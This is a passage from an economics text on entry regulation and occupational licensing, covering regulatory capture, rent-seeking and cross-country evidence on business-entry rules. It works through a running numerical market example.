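In the models so far, the government acts first and firms respond, but an incumbent may act before the government decides whether to admit a rival. Kim's *Inefficiency of the Subgame Optimal Entry Regulation* (1997) analyzes a two-period game between an incumbent, a potential entrant and a welfare-maximizing government. The government makes the best decision it can at the time, but the incumbent foresees this and changes its behavior to get the entrant excluded. Welfare ends up lower than if the government had never intervened.

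An adapted version of the market example shows how this might happen. Suppose one incumbent and one possible rival both have unit costs of 20. The government would admit the rival, because welfare is 2,644 with two firms and 2,300 with one. Now suppose the incumbent can spend 1,200 to reduce its unit cost to zero. If it does, the rival would take sales from a more efficient firm and add only 50 to welfare before its entry cost of 100, so the government would exclude it.

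The incumbent would invest, because as a protected monopolist it would earn 2,500, or 1,300 after the cost of the investment, compared with 711 if it did not invest and faced the rival. Without regulation it would not invest, because it would have to share the market anyway and would earn only 400 after that cost. Welfare is therefore 2,450 with the regulator and 2,644 without one. A government that could bind itself to admit the rival whether or not the incumbent invested would avoid this loss, but it would have to keep its promise even after the investment had made exclusion the better choice.

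Kim (2000), in *Limit Pricing through Entry Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for an incumbent that uses its price to influence later demand. The incumbent could sometimes keep rivals out on its own, but it prefers that the government do so. The government is not corrupt or mistaken about the facts in either model.

The result can reverse if the government lacks information. *Optimality of Entry Regulation under Incomplete Information* (Kim 2010) models a smaller version of the market example. In the units used here, the incumbent's unit cost is either 0 or 20, and the government sees only its price. An efficient incumbent charges about 30 in the first period, instead of its monopoly price of 50, to prove that it is efficient so that the government will exclude its rival. An inefficient firm would lose too much by charging so little. The government then makes the same decision it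 would have made with full information, and customers get a lower price in the meantime.

Whether the government gains depends on what the incumbent does to influence it. A price cut benefits customers, while an investment made only to win protection may waste resources. Kim adds that if the two firms' costs tend to rise and fall together, the incumbent would instead raise its price to make the rival look inefficient, which would hurt customers. In some cases the government can improve the outcome by announcing a rule in advance. If it promises to exclude the rival only when the incumbent's price is 20 or less, an efficient incumbent will charge 20.

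### Minimum standards and required training

A license meant to secure quality should control which firms enter rather than how many. In 1979, the economist Hayne Leland examined markets in which customers can't judge quality before they buy. Suppose 100 careful home inspectors and 100 careless ones can each do one inspection. A careful inspection is worth 100 to a customer, and the inspector won't do it for less than 70. A careless one is worth 20 and costs 10. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value of 60, so the careful inspectors leave. The remaining inspections yield a total gain of 1,000. If the state licenses only careful inspectors, the gain is 3,000.

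A standard can also do harm. If a careless inspection were worth 50, the average value would be 75, everybody would stay in business, and the total gain would be 7,000. Requiring a license would then reduce the gain to 3,000. Leland found that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, though they are not generally the ideal solution. In the original example, reliable certification of careful inspectors would yield 4,000, because customers who wanted a cheap inspection could still buy one. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland thought certification was probably better than licensing.

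Leland also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard would probably set it too high. A stricter standard makes the service scarcer and raises its price, which the profession counts as a gain although customers pay it. If a harder test reduced the three firms in the market example to one without improving quality, total profit would rise from 900 to 1,500, while welfare would fall by 400. Members are especially likely to support such a test if it applies only to newcomers.

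These conclusions depend on assumptions about sellers. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality generally causes problems of this kind and that a standard may or may not help. But under a different assumption about sellers' costs, Metzger found that quality isn't always too low and that licensing isn't always desirable. An official therefore needs more evidence to justify a license than customers' inability to judge quality.

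In Leland's model, sellers differ in quality from the start, whereas in Shapiro's *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986), they choose how well to work, and a license requires a minimum amount of training. The state cannot watch a surgeon during every operation, but it can check that the surgeon has finished medical school. Training makes good work more likely, so the requirement reduces the temptation to provide bad work, but it also raises prices. Shapiro found that licensing tends to benefit customers who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't. For example, people have to pay for a lawyer with years of training even if they need only a simple will. Total surplus may still rise if customers can't observe how much training a seller has.

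Customers who can't afford the higher price may go without the service or do the work themselves. For this reason, Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, described licensing as having an ambiguous effect on the quality of what people actually consume.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated this trade-off by comparing American states that license different occupations. Customers' greater willingness to pay offset about 80 percent of the increase in prices, and higher wages offset 60 percent of workers' cost for the required training. On average, licensing reduced the total surplus from an occupation by 12 percent. This estimate covers occupations that only some states license, where the argument for licensing is probably weaker than it is for surgeons. The effects appeared more favorable in occupations that more states license.

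### When a license is worth keeping

Training and tests take place before a license is issued, and a holder may cut corners afterward. The government can deter this by threatening to revoke the license, but the threat works only if the license is worth keeping.

Let V be the present value of the rent a holder expects after this year, let g be what it gains by cutting corners this year, and let p be the chance that it loses the license as a result. If the holder behaves, it keeps V. If it cuts corners, it gains g but keeps V only with probability 1 − p. It therefore behaves if

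p × V > g

Suppose the figures in the market example, including the entry cost, are yearly amounts and the interest rate is 10 percent. With three free licenses, each holder expects a rent of 300 a year, so the value of a license, V, is 3,000. If cutting corners leads to revocation one time in ten, the expected loss is 300. Under the license-value condition, a holder will then behave if it would gain less than 300 by cutting corners.

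With seven firms there is no rent, so revocation deters nothing. With four, the rent is 156 a year and V is 1,560, so the chance of revocation would have to be about 19 percent to deter a gain of 300. Better inspection can replace some of the rent by raising that chance. If inspection can't improve, the government may have to allow fewer firms to ensure safety than it would if it only wanted to limit duplicated costs.

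An annual license fee of 300 would take all the rent and leave the holder with nothing to lose. A single nonrefundable payment at the start could collect the same value, but the holder would still lose 3,000 of future income if it misbehaved. Entry costs that a firm can't recover have a similar effect, because a firm that has to close loses the income that would have repaid them. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) applies this reasoning to markets without a regulator. A price above cost can guarantee quality there, because a firm that cheats loses its customers and the future profit from them.

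Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz applied the argument to banks in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). In their model, a bank can invest prudently or gamble. The gamble has a lower expected return overall, but the bank keeps the winnings if it succeeds, while depositors or their insurer bear much of the loss if it fails. A bank that fails loses its license, so a bank invests prudently only if the extra profit from gambling is smaller than the chance of failure times the value of the license. When banks compete freely for deposits, they raise the interest rates they offer until the license is worth too little to prevent gambling.

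The usual remedy is to make owners put up more of their own money, which gives them more to lose. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz note that this capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers future profits and makes the license less valuable. They find that adding a ceiling on deposit rates can work better than capital requirements alone, because the ceiling preserves the rent. In other industries, an expensive safety standard can also reduce the license's value. If compliance cost each of the three firms in the market example 50 a year, V would fall from 3,000 to 2,500, and a holder would have less reason to obey any rule that inspectors couldn't easily check.

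The license-value condition holds only if license holders earn a rent. Critics of licensing fear this rent because it also gives holders a reason to lobby against new licenses. Holders still have this motive if they are charged for the license at the start, as taxi medallion owners do after paying for their medallions.

A large rent can also make the threat of revocation less credible. If the government closes one of three firms and can't replace it, welfare falls by only 56 a year. Closing a monopolist would reduce welfare by 2,300 a year, so a monopolist may reasonably expect the government to forgive it. The threat is more credible if another firm is ready to take over the license.

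### Liability and charges on harm

A flat license fee, like a cap, does not make firms more careful. Liability and a tax on harm reward precautions directly, because both make a firm pay for the harm it causes.

Suppose each firm in the market example causes an expected harm of 200 to outsiders, which it could prevent by spending 50. Firms that don't have to pay for the harm won't take the precaution. With free entry, seven careless firms would enter, and welfare would be 1,050. The best cap, two firms, would raise welfare to 2,244, but both firms would still be careless. If firms had to pay for any harm they caused, each would spend the 50. This would raise the cost of entry to 150, so five firms would enter, and welfare would be 2,361. Liability alone would do better than the best cap alone. Adding a cap of three firms to liability would raise welfare to 2,550.

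Liability fails when the harm is more than a firm can pay. Suppose the expected harm of 200 comes from a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs 20,000, and the firm has assets of only 2,000. The firm expects to pay only 20, which is less than the precaution costs, so it doesn't take the precaution. The government could collect a charge based on risk before any disaster, but only if it could measure the risk. If it can check the precaution more easily than the risk, it can require the precaution as a condition of the license. It could also require insurance against the full 20,000, which would give the insurer a reason to do the checking.

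## Formal models of regulatory capture

In nearly all the models discussed so far, the government tries to maximize total welfare and fails only when it lacks information or can't keep a promise. Economists who model capture assume instead that politicians and officials have aims of their own, such as staying in office, and ask what rules they would make.

### What an industry wants from the state

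Stigler starts from the state's legal power to coerce people, for example by taxing them or forbidding them to open a business. Since an industry can profit from this power, he treats regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians. His central claim is that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit. He regards burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions that the same theory can explain.

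In Stigler's account, an industry may want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, help in fixing prices, and rules that affect related products. Butter producers, for example, would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

A cash subsidy attracts new firms. Suppose the state gave the firms in the market example 900 to divide equally, however many there were. Six more firms would enter, and competition and the extra entry costs would use up nearly all the money, leaving thirteen firms with a combined profit of about 24. If the state issued only three licenses instead, their holders would keep a rent of 900. Stigler explains American oil import quotas this way. They cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and he thought the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it hadn't had to share it with new refiners.

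Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, objected that the government could limit a subsidy to firms already in business when it was granted. Stigler's argument therefore also needs a reason why politicians don't do this. Perhaps voters notice a subsidy more easily than a quota.

Price-fixing is most valuable to firms that already control entry. In the market example, three licensed firms would earn 900 if they competed and 1,300 if a regulator fixed the price at 60. Without a limit on entry, new firms would use up the profit, as they do when a cartel fixes the price.

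### Why a small group can outbid a large one

An industry usually gains less from regulation than everyone else loses. In the market example, if a captured regulator replaced free entry with a single license, the holder would gain 1,500 and customers would lose 1,650. Welfare would fall by 150, to 2,300. Customers could in principle outbid the firm, and Stigler thought voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote.

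His explanation of why they don't get their way begins with the difference between voting and shopping. Travelers who choose a train over a plane decide only for themselves and need to know only about that trip. A political decision binds everyone, so everyone must be able to take part at the same time, including people who don't care about the question. Holding a vote on every question would be too expensive, so voters elect representatives to decide many questions and have little reason to study any one of them.

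Suppose the loss of 1,650 in the market example is spread over 1,650 customers, so each loses 1. Suppose also that it would cost each customer 2 to find out about the license and complain to a legislator. No customer will complain, but the firm would spend up to 1,500 to get the license.

A representative who refused favors to ten large industries would face ten determined opponents at the next election. Most of the voters who gained from the refusals would not notice. Industries offer politicians votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and fund-raising, in exchange for regulation. Stigler suggests that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can reward a legislator who is a lawyer by hiring the legislator's firm, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who is a physician.

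Small groups don't always get the regulation they want. A firm may leave the lobbying to others, since it will benefit from the regulation anyway, and their opponents may also be small and well organized. Stigler expects an occupation that serves the general public to get a license more easily than one that works for a few large employers, who would resist paying higher wages. He also says that some trades, such as domestic service, could gain little from a license because nobody could enforce it.

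Even an industry that wins favorable regulation doesn't get everything a cartel would choose. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. Hearings also cause expensive delays, and outsiders get a say, as when towns object to closing an unprofitable railroad line.

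### A politician who also needs customers' support

In 1976, Sam Peltzman developed Stigler's argument into a formal model in which customers also have some influence. Its main result, as Carrigan and Coglianese summarize it in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, is that a rational regulator seeks the most support from all the groups involved, so it doesn't give the industry everything it wants.

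In the model, a politician's support rises with the industry's profit and falls as the price rises. The politician raises the price until

support gained from higher profit = support lost from the higher price

for a small further increase. At the monopoly price, profit has reached its peak, so a small price cut costs the firm almost nothing but still pleases customers. Suppose one firm in the market example has the only license and a politician sets its price. Cutting the price from 60 to 55 would cost the firm 25 and benefit customers by about 212. The politician would do this even if a dollar for customers brought only 12 percent as much support as a dollar for the firm. If it brought half as much, the politician would set the price at about 47. The price would fall to 20, the cost of making another unit, only if customers' dollars counted fully.

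The same reasoning applies if the politician chooses the number of licenses and lets the holders compete. The politician does best with one license if they value a dollar to customers at less than about 45 cents of profit, and with two if they value it at between 45 and 85 cents. With two firms, total welfare is 2,644, so a politician who favors the industry can still raise total welfare above its level under free entry, although customers would be about 1,028 worse off. This would be a mild form of what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because industry influence would reduce the 250 gain from the best cap to 194 without eliminating it.

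Peltzman later concluded that the theory better explains what happens once a regulator exists than why governments create or abolish regulation. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, he notes that industries often fight new regulation, then help shape it once they lose. They have learned to deal with the existing rules and don't want to waste that knowledge.

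He saw this in 1971 as a White House economist working on a plan to let railroads and truckers compete more freely. The Republican leader in the House of Representatives, Gerald Ford, killed the plan because most districts had some truckers and a branch of their union. Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority. The truckers still opposed it, but inflation had made lower prices politically valuable, and the government was spending billions of dollars on bankrupt railroads. A model based only on the size and organization of interest groups would not have predicted this change.

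### Posner's objections to both theories

Posner thought that neither the public interest theory nor the capture theory had substantial empirical support. If regulation arose to correct market failures, as the public interest theory holds, it should appear mainly where a few firms dominate a market or where firms affect outsiders. Research had found no such pattern, and the government regulated trucking and taxis, though Posner saw little reason to control entry in either industry.

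Defenders of the public interest theory replied that agencies had good aims but carried them out badly. Posner answered that influential supporters of a law had often wanted the results that critics later called failures. Railroads, for example, supported the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 because it restricted price discrimination, which was undermining their cartels. He also objected that the theory did not explain how the public interest becomes law. Even a policy that 51 percent of voters favor might harm the other 49 percent far more than it benefits the majority.

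In an older theory of capture, political scientists proposed that an industry gradually takes over the agency meant to control it. Posner asked why an industry strong enough to do this couldn't have stopped the government from creating the agency. The theory also didn't explain which industry would win when one agency regulated railroads, trucks and barges, or why customers couldn't capture an agency.

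Stigler's version avoids some of these problems because it allows any well-organized group to win, but it can be made to fit almost any outcome. A few firms can organize easily, but they need the government less because they may be able to collude without it. A large group of firms is harder to organize but has more votes, and it may have just as much money, since 10,000 firms giving $1 each raise as much as ten giving $1,000 each. The theory can therefore explain the regulation of both farming and local telephone service after the fact without having predicted either.

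Researchers had also chosen to study industries that already looked captured, and had neglected laws that no narrow interest group had obviously wanted, such as those on car safety and pollution. Posner knew of three statistical tests of the theory, two of them by Stigler, and thought only one clearly supported it.

Posner also asked why politicians spend so much effort defending regulation as good for the public if it is simply a sale. He suspected that this language makes it harder for voters to find out who benefits. If so, a law's stated purpose is weak evidence of its real one. But he warned against dismissing stated purposes too quickly. For example, the Arab oil embargo had just made restricting oil imports for national security look less absurd.

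### Spending to win a rent

So far, the rent has been a transfer from customers to firms, but it becomes a loss to society if firms use up resources to get it. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls that he developed this idea to explain why economists' estimates of the harm from monopoly were so small. Two of them put it below 0.1 percent of American national product. The economists counted the sales lost because of high prices but treated monopoly profit as a harmless transfer. In a 1967 article, Tullock argued that firms invest in getting monopolies. If a firm can win a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99, it will do so, and its accounts will show a gain of only $1. Three journals had rejected the article, and Stigler signed one of the rejection letters, which said the ideas were already well known.

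Firms can also spend money on things other than lobbying to win licenses. Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which introduced the term "rent-seeking," describes several ways in which firms compete for import licenses. If the government issues licenses in proportion to factory capacity, firms build capacity they don't need. If it divides licenses equally among applicants, too many small importers go into business. Published formulas like these can be wasteful even if nobody breaks the law. If officials instead decide case by case, firms move to the capital, pay bribes or hire officials' relatives.

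A bribe is a transfer to the official, but Krueger points out that it may also lead to waste. If government jobs bring in bribes, more people will spend years getting the required education or stay unemployed while they wait for a post. She estimated that rents in India in 1964 were worth 7.3 percent of national income, and that rents from import licenses alone in Turkey in 1968 were worth about 15 percent of national product. She found no way to measure how much people spent competing for these rents.

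In the market example, issuing three licenses stops being worthwhile if firms use up more than 250 of the 900 in rent, or about 28 percent, competing for them. Spending by unsuccessful applicants counts toward the 250, as does anything customers spend to oppose the restriction. Bribes and other payments count only to the extent that they lead someone to use up resources.

In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, Posner (1974) assumes that firms use up the entire rent, because they keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to their expected winnings. With three licenses, welfare would then be 1,800, or 650 below free entry. The 650 equals what customers lose from the restriction, because the firms end up with nothing. With one license, welfare would be 800.

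Firms might spend less than this and still eliminate the gain from restricting entry. Suppose two groups of three firms compete for all three licenses, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each group would spend 225, because each dollar beyond that would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. Together they would use up 450, half the rent. They would spend less if one group was almost certain to win or if the government made it hard to influence the decision.

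A looser cap is less vulnerable to rent-seeking. Five licenses would raise welfare by only 161 and create a rent of 389, so firms would have to waste 41 percent of the rent to eliminate the gain. A fee or an auction can reduce the waste further by collecting the rent for the public. Krueger proves a similar result for trade, where competition for import licenses makes a quota more harmful than a tariff that admits the same quantity of goods. But people might compete over how the government spends the revenue from a fee, auction or tariff.

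### Payment by threat

Politicians can also profit from regulation at an industry's expense. Stigler thought competition between parties would limit what they could charge, because voters and industries could turn to the opposition. If one party dominated, he expected it to invite requests for protection and charge more for granting them. In 1987, the economist Fred McChesney argued that politicians can also collect money by threatening to harm an industry and then accepting payment not to.

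Suppose that three firms in the market example have licenses, and a politician proposes to issue a fourth. Each holder's profit would fall from 300 to 156, so together they would pay up to 432 to stop the proposal. If they pay, the number of licenses stays at three and the price stays at 40. A record of the laws that passed would therefore show neither the proposal nor the payment. This makes the theory hard to test, since a proposal that failed because of a payment looks like one that failed on its merits.

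Firms that expect such demands will treat them like an entry fee, so a moderate demand could raise welfare if the payments used up no resources. But an official who keeps the money has the same incentive as a treasury that seeks only revenue, which is to collect 1,500 from a single license holder.

A regulator captured by one firm would also issue a single license, and customers would pay 60 in both cases. The firm would keep the 1,500 under capture, while the official would collect it under the tollbooth view. Entry would be difficult and prices high either way, so an investigator also needs to know who got the money.

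### Favoring incumbents without capture

Carrigan and Coglianese think some of Stigler's language exaggerates the power of business. Companies often oppose costly rules and lose, as many did when the United States adopted new environmental and consumer protections. Within a few years of Stigler's article, the government also began to deregulate airlines and trucking, industries whose entry controls he had used as examples. But they add that he never claimed an industry could get everything it wanted. They treat influence as a matter of degree, so a single defeat or victory isn't enough to refute the theory or to prove that an industry controls its regulator.

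Stigler wrote in 1975 that researchers should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. Carpenter used a mathematical model, published in 2004, to show that this can lead to the wrong conclusion. A regulator that approves products wants to avoid blame for approving a dangerous one, and it knows more about older firms, so it may favor them even if they have no influence over it.

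Suppose that half of all firms are careful and half are careless. One percent of a careful firm's products are dangerous, compared with 9 percent of a careless firm's. The regulator can't tell which kind of firm a newcomer is, so it estimates a 5 percent chance that the newcomer's product is dangerous. An established firm with a record of 40 safe products is probably careful, so the regulator's estimate for its next product is about 1.3 percent. If the regulator requires extra tests whenever the risk is above 2 percent, the newcomer will have to pay for them and the established firm won't, even if the newcomer is just as careful.

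In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter reports that a later version of the model fits the behavior of the US Food and Drug Administration much better than Stigler's theory does. A barrier can still do harm when the regulator is honest. In the market example, the price would rise from 40 to about 47 if the cost of extra tests kept the third firm out.

Regulators may also be too cautious for reasons unrelated to incumbents. In the same collection, the economist Andrei Shleifer discusses the FDA's decision to pause Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after seven cases of blood clots in about seven million doses. He argues that the agency would have faced severe consequences for a few deaths from the vaccine but none for thousands of additional infections. He doesn't think rival vaccine makers caused the pause, though they might have benefited from it.

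### Raising barriers and weakening rules

Stigler was mainly concerned with capture that keeps rivals out, whereas what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture weakens the rules. The two forms can affect the same market very differently.

Suppose again that each firm in the market example can prevent an expected harm of 200 by spending 50 on a precaution. With three licenses and an enforced precaution, welfare is 2,550. If a captured regulator issues only one license but still enforces the precaution, the price rises to 60 and welfare falls to 2,250. If it keeps three licenses but stops enforcing the precaution, the firms save 150 in total, outsiders suffer an expected harm of 600, and welfare falls to 2,100. Ending enforcement therefore lowers welfare more than cutting the number of licenses does, even though it leaves the price and the number of firms unchanged.

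An industry has more to gain from weak rules when entry is restricted. If anyone could enter, lower compliance costs would attract new firms until the extra profit was gone. With only three licenses, the holders would keep the 150. In a market with free entry, incumbents that have already paid to comply may even want to keep a strict rule, because newcomers would have to pay too.

The two forms of capture should therefore leave different evidence, and so should an honest regulator that simply knows more about incumbents.

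| What to observe | Capture that raises barriers | Capture that weakens rules | Honest regulator that knows incumbents better |
|---|---|---|---|
| What incumbents lobby for | Tougher requirements for entrants | Exemptions, delays and fewer inspections | Could be either |
| Newcomers with safety records as good as incumbents' | Still face delay or refusal | Get in about as easily | Get in about as easily |
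| Enforcement against incumbents | Need not change | Becomes weaker even where violations are common | Becomes lighter only for firms with good records |
| Prices and profits | Both rise | Profits rise as compliance costs fall; prices need not rise | Both may rise until newcomers build up records |
| Harm to the public from unsafe products | Need not change | Rises | Should not rise |

Carpenter warns that corrosive capture is hard to prove without an independent standard of the public interest. Evidence that smoking is harmful provides one for tobacco regulation. Without such a standard, a regulator that drops a useless rule looks the same as one that has given in to the industry.

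A single rule can combine both forms. Carrigan and Coglianese give the example of a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement and so raises newcomers' relative costs. If the requirement concerns safety, the clause also lets existing firms remain as dangerous as before. Those firms would have good reason to support the law in public, while their lobbyists might concentrate on the exemption.

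## Statistical comparisons across states and countries

If industries get favorable regulation because they are politically strong, the states where an industry is strongest should have the rules that suit it best. Stigler tested this by comparing American states' truck weight limits and how early they licensed various occupations.

### Stigler's two tests

In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, every state limited the size and weight of trucks, even those that needed no license. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Stigler considered the railroads' part in these rules beyond dispute.

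He looked for the same influence elsewhere using regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with each of several others while holding the rest constant. He expected states to set higher weight limits where there were more trucks per 1,000 farm residents, because farmers with trucks would want them. He also expected higher limits where railroads carried freight farther on average, because trucks threatened railroads mainly over short distances and those with long hauls would resist less. Finally, he expected higher limits where a larger share of highways had a good surface, because those roads could bear more weight. All three relationships were in the expected direction and statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce them.

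The relationship with railroad hauls matters most for the theory, but capture is not the only possible explanation for it. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on work by Carpenter, point out that long hauls are typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

For licensing, Stigler compared the year in which each state first regulated an occupation with the occupation's share of the state's workers and the fraction of its members who lived in large cities. A large occupation has more votes, and he thought one concentrated in cities could organize more easily. Nine of the estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted. More than half were not significant, and many of those pointed the opposite way.

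When he pooled the occupations, their size made no detectable difference to when states licensed them, but the share of their members living in large cities did. He estimated that a state where 60 percent of an occupation's members lived in large cities licensed it about five years earlier than a state where 20 percent did. Veterinarians had an organized group of customers, and states with a lot of livestock licensed them later, as the theory would suggest.

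Stigler called these results "not robust" and blamed crude data. For barbers, he used the 1930 census, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910. Coglianese later objected in ProMarket that Stigler had used the most basic kind of regression and had not checked whether the results would hold under a different method. Better data would not have solved the main problem, which is that city dwellers may also have had more need of licensing.

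### Buyers who can't judge quality

Law and Kim (2004) argue in *Specialization and Regulation* that licensing spread with cities and specialized knowledge because both made it harder for consumers to assess quality. A newcomer to Chicago in 1900, for example, lacked the knowledge of local doctors that villagers had, and medicine itself was becoming harder for a layperson to judge. Law and Kim studied eleven American occupations between 1880 and 1930, using the census to estimate what made a state more likely to adopt a license by a given year.

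There was some evidence for both explanations. States with more urban populations were quicker to license architects, attorneys, physicians and veterinarians. States with more practitioners per person were quicker to license eight of the eleven occupations, including barbers and plumbers. But practitioners might want licensing either to keep out rivals or to persuade customers that they weren't quacks, so their support for licensing doesn't show which motive mattered.

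The two explanations differ more clearly in what should happen after licensing is introduced. Law and Kim found that licensing slowed growth in the number of architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians, but not in the other seven occupations. Beauticians became more numerous. Of the four occupations where growth slowed, all but architects sold directly to the public and could do serious harm, and a license meant to protect customers should be strictest in such occupations.

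Reverse causation complicates these comparisons. States with many dentists were more likely to license them, which could hide a reduction in entry caused by licensing. Law and Kim tried to avoid this problem by using the number of other occupations a state licensed to predict whether it licensed dentists. Their method works only if a state's general readiness to license had no other connection with growth in the number of dentists. A state that was modernizing quickly might have been both readier to license and gaining dentists faster.

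In their evidence on medicine, the rules that most reduced the number of physicians were requirements for four years of medical school and two years of college before it. These rules probably also made physicians more competent. States with stricter licensing had lower death rates in childbirth, in infancy and from appendicitis, where a competent physician could help, but not from cancer, which no physician could then treat effectively. General improvements in health would be less likely to produce this pattern, though better hospitals could also have produced it.

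Law and Kim also found no effect of stricter licensing on physicians' incomes. The economists Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets had argued that physicians earned more than dentists because entry was restricted. Law and Kim used the same survey but compared states. Their result is weaker than the evidence from death rates. The survey covered only 1929 to 1932, when the Depression was disrupting incomes and states differed in only a few requirements, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

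Lawsuits against physicians increased under stricter licensing, a result physicians hadn't wanted. Law and Kim suggest that licensing clarified the expected standard of care, which made it easier to prove that a physician had fallen short. They conclude that the evidence from this period favors customer protection over capture as the explanation for licensing, but they don't rule out capture. They also retell a story from 1952 in which a governor asked a trade's representatives whether they wanted a license to protect the public or to create a monopoly, and their spokesman said they wanted a little of each.

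### Counting the steps to open a business

In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) compared what an entrepreneur in each of 85 countries had to do in 1999 before legally opening a business. They used official documents, checked them with government agencies and paid at least one local law firm in each country for an independent report.

The study used the same hypothetical firm in every country so that the results would be comparable. The firm was a domestically owned limited liability company in the country's largest city, with between 5 and 50 employees and rented premises. Its starting capital was ten times the country's income per person, or the legal minimum if that was higher. It did not trade abroad, and it was exempt from any rules specific to its industry, including environmental ones.

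A step counted as a procedure only if the law required it before the business opened and the entrepreneur had to deal with somebody outside the firm. In Bulgaria, collecting a registration certificate and paying for it at a bank counted as two procedures. Time was measured in official business days, assuming that steps were taken simultaneously where possible and that each office visited took at least one day. Cost included official fees and related expenses but not bribes.

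| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 2 (Australia, Canada) | 10.5 | 21 (Dominican Republic) |
| Business days | 2 (Australia, Canada) | 47 | 152 (Madagascar) |
| Cost, as a share of yearly income per person | 0.5% (United States) | 47% | 463% (Dominican Republic) |

Wealth explains only part of the variation. The richest quarter of countries required an average of about 7 procedures to start a business, and the others about 12. But even among rich countries, New Zealand required 3 procedures and 3 days, while France required 15 procedures and 53 days. A French founder had to submit proof of a clean criminal record and a certificate of marital status, among other documents.

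These figures describe the law, which people may not follow. In Georgia, the official route took 69 business days and cost $375, but an advisory firm would complete the process in three days for $610. Djankov and colleagues used the official figures because they wanted to study the rules themselves.

### What accompanies heavy entry rules

Djankov and colleagues next tested whether countries with more procedures had better products, less pollution or healthier people, as we would expect if the procedures protect the public. They ran each comparison with and without a control for income per person, because poor countries tend to have both more procedures and worse outcomes. The table uses their estimates with this control to show how outcomes differ between two countries with the same income per person when one requires twice as many procedures as the other.

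| Outcome | Country with twice as many procedures |
|---|---|
| Certificates of compliance with international quality standards | 0.11 fewer per 1,000 people |
| Water pollution | No clear difference |
| Deaths from accidental poisoning | No clear difference |
| Deaths from intestinal infections | About twice as many |
| Size of the unofficial economy | 4.5 percentage points of national product larger |
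| Unofficial employment | 9.6 percentage points higher |
| Business people's rating of competition | No clear difference |
| Corruption score, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best) | 1.3 points worse |

None of this supports the public interest theory, but the figure for intestinal infections also suggests a problem with the method. Company registration procedures can hardly double deaths from these infections. Countries with many procedures must differ from the others in ways that income doesn't capture, such as the quality of their water or hospitals, and these differences could also account for some of the other results.

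Djankov and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that a well-meaning government may have to rely on permits, even if they work badly, where firms are dishonest, courts are weak and the press is restricted. When they added measures of press freedom and court efficiency, more procedures were still not associated with better outcomes.

The link between entry procedures and corruption was more than twice as strong in the richer half of the sample as in the poorer half. This suggests that the corruption is not just an accident of poor countries copying the rules of rich ones with good intentions and then finding that their officials sell exemptions. That explanation would predict the strongest link in poor countries.

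"The Regulation of Entry" puts more weight on what sort of government regulates entry heavily. If the rules serve the public, governments that answer to the public should have more of them. The paper compares the number of procedures with six measures of democracy and limited government, one at a time, again controlling for income. On five of the measures, more democratic or more limited governments had fewer procedures. The most autocratic countries were estimated to have about 70 percent more procedures than the least autocratic ones at the same income. For the sixth measure, political rights, the relationship was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

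A country's legal tradition predicted the number of procedures much better than any of these political measures. Countries whose commercial law came from France required about twice as many procedures as countries with English law and the same income. Djankov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help to choose between the theories, because governments in the French tradition might be more willing to correct market failures. They also entered the political measures and legal tradition in separate regressions, so their published results don't show how much of the link with democracy would remain among countries with the same legal tradition.

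### Officials or incumbents

In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov and colleagues found that the main beneficiaries of entry regulation appear to be politicians and bureaucrats, as the tollbooth view holds. The paper is nonetheless sometimes cited as proof that established firms write the rules to keep out competitors.

The evidence on pollution and product quality can't separate this view from capture, but evidence on profits might, since captured rules should leave the rent with incumbents. Djankov and colleagues found no sign of higher profits among publicly traded companies where entry rules were heavier, though they called their profit figures very crude. Business people reported weaker competition in countries with more procedures, as capture predicts, but most of that difference disappeared once they controlled for income.

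The clearest prediction of the tollbooth view is that heavy rules and corruption will go together. They do, and Djankov and colleagues checked that this wasn't merely because some corruption ratings include red tape. But the ratings come from surveys and experts and cover corruption in general, so they don't separately measure bribes for business permits. Causation could also run the other way. A legislature worried that any one official might take a bribe could require several to approve each application.

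High official fees are also a poor test of the theories. They would help incumbents by deterring entrants, but a corrupt official might prefer low fees, which leave applicants with more money for bribes. Djankov and colleagues therefore used fees mainly to describe entry rules and relied on the number of procedures to compare the theories.

Politicians in many of the 85 countries ran businesses of their own, so officials and incumbents were sometimes the same people. A minister who owns a cement company can take a bribe from a competitor applying for a permit and also gain by turning the competitor away.

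### Comparing industries within a country

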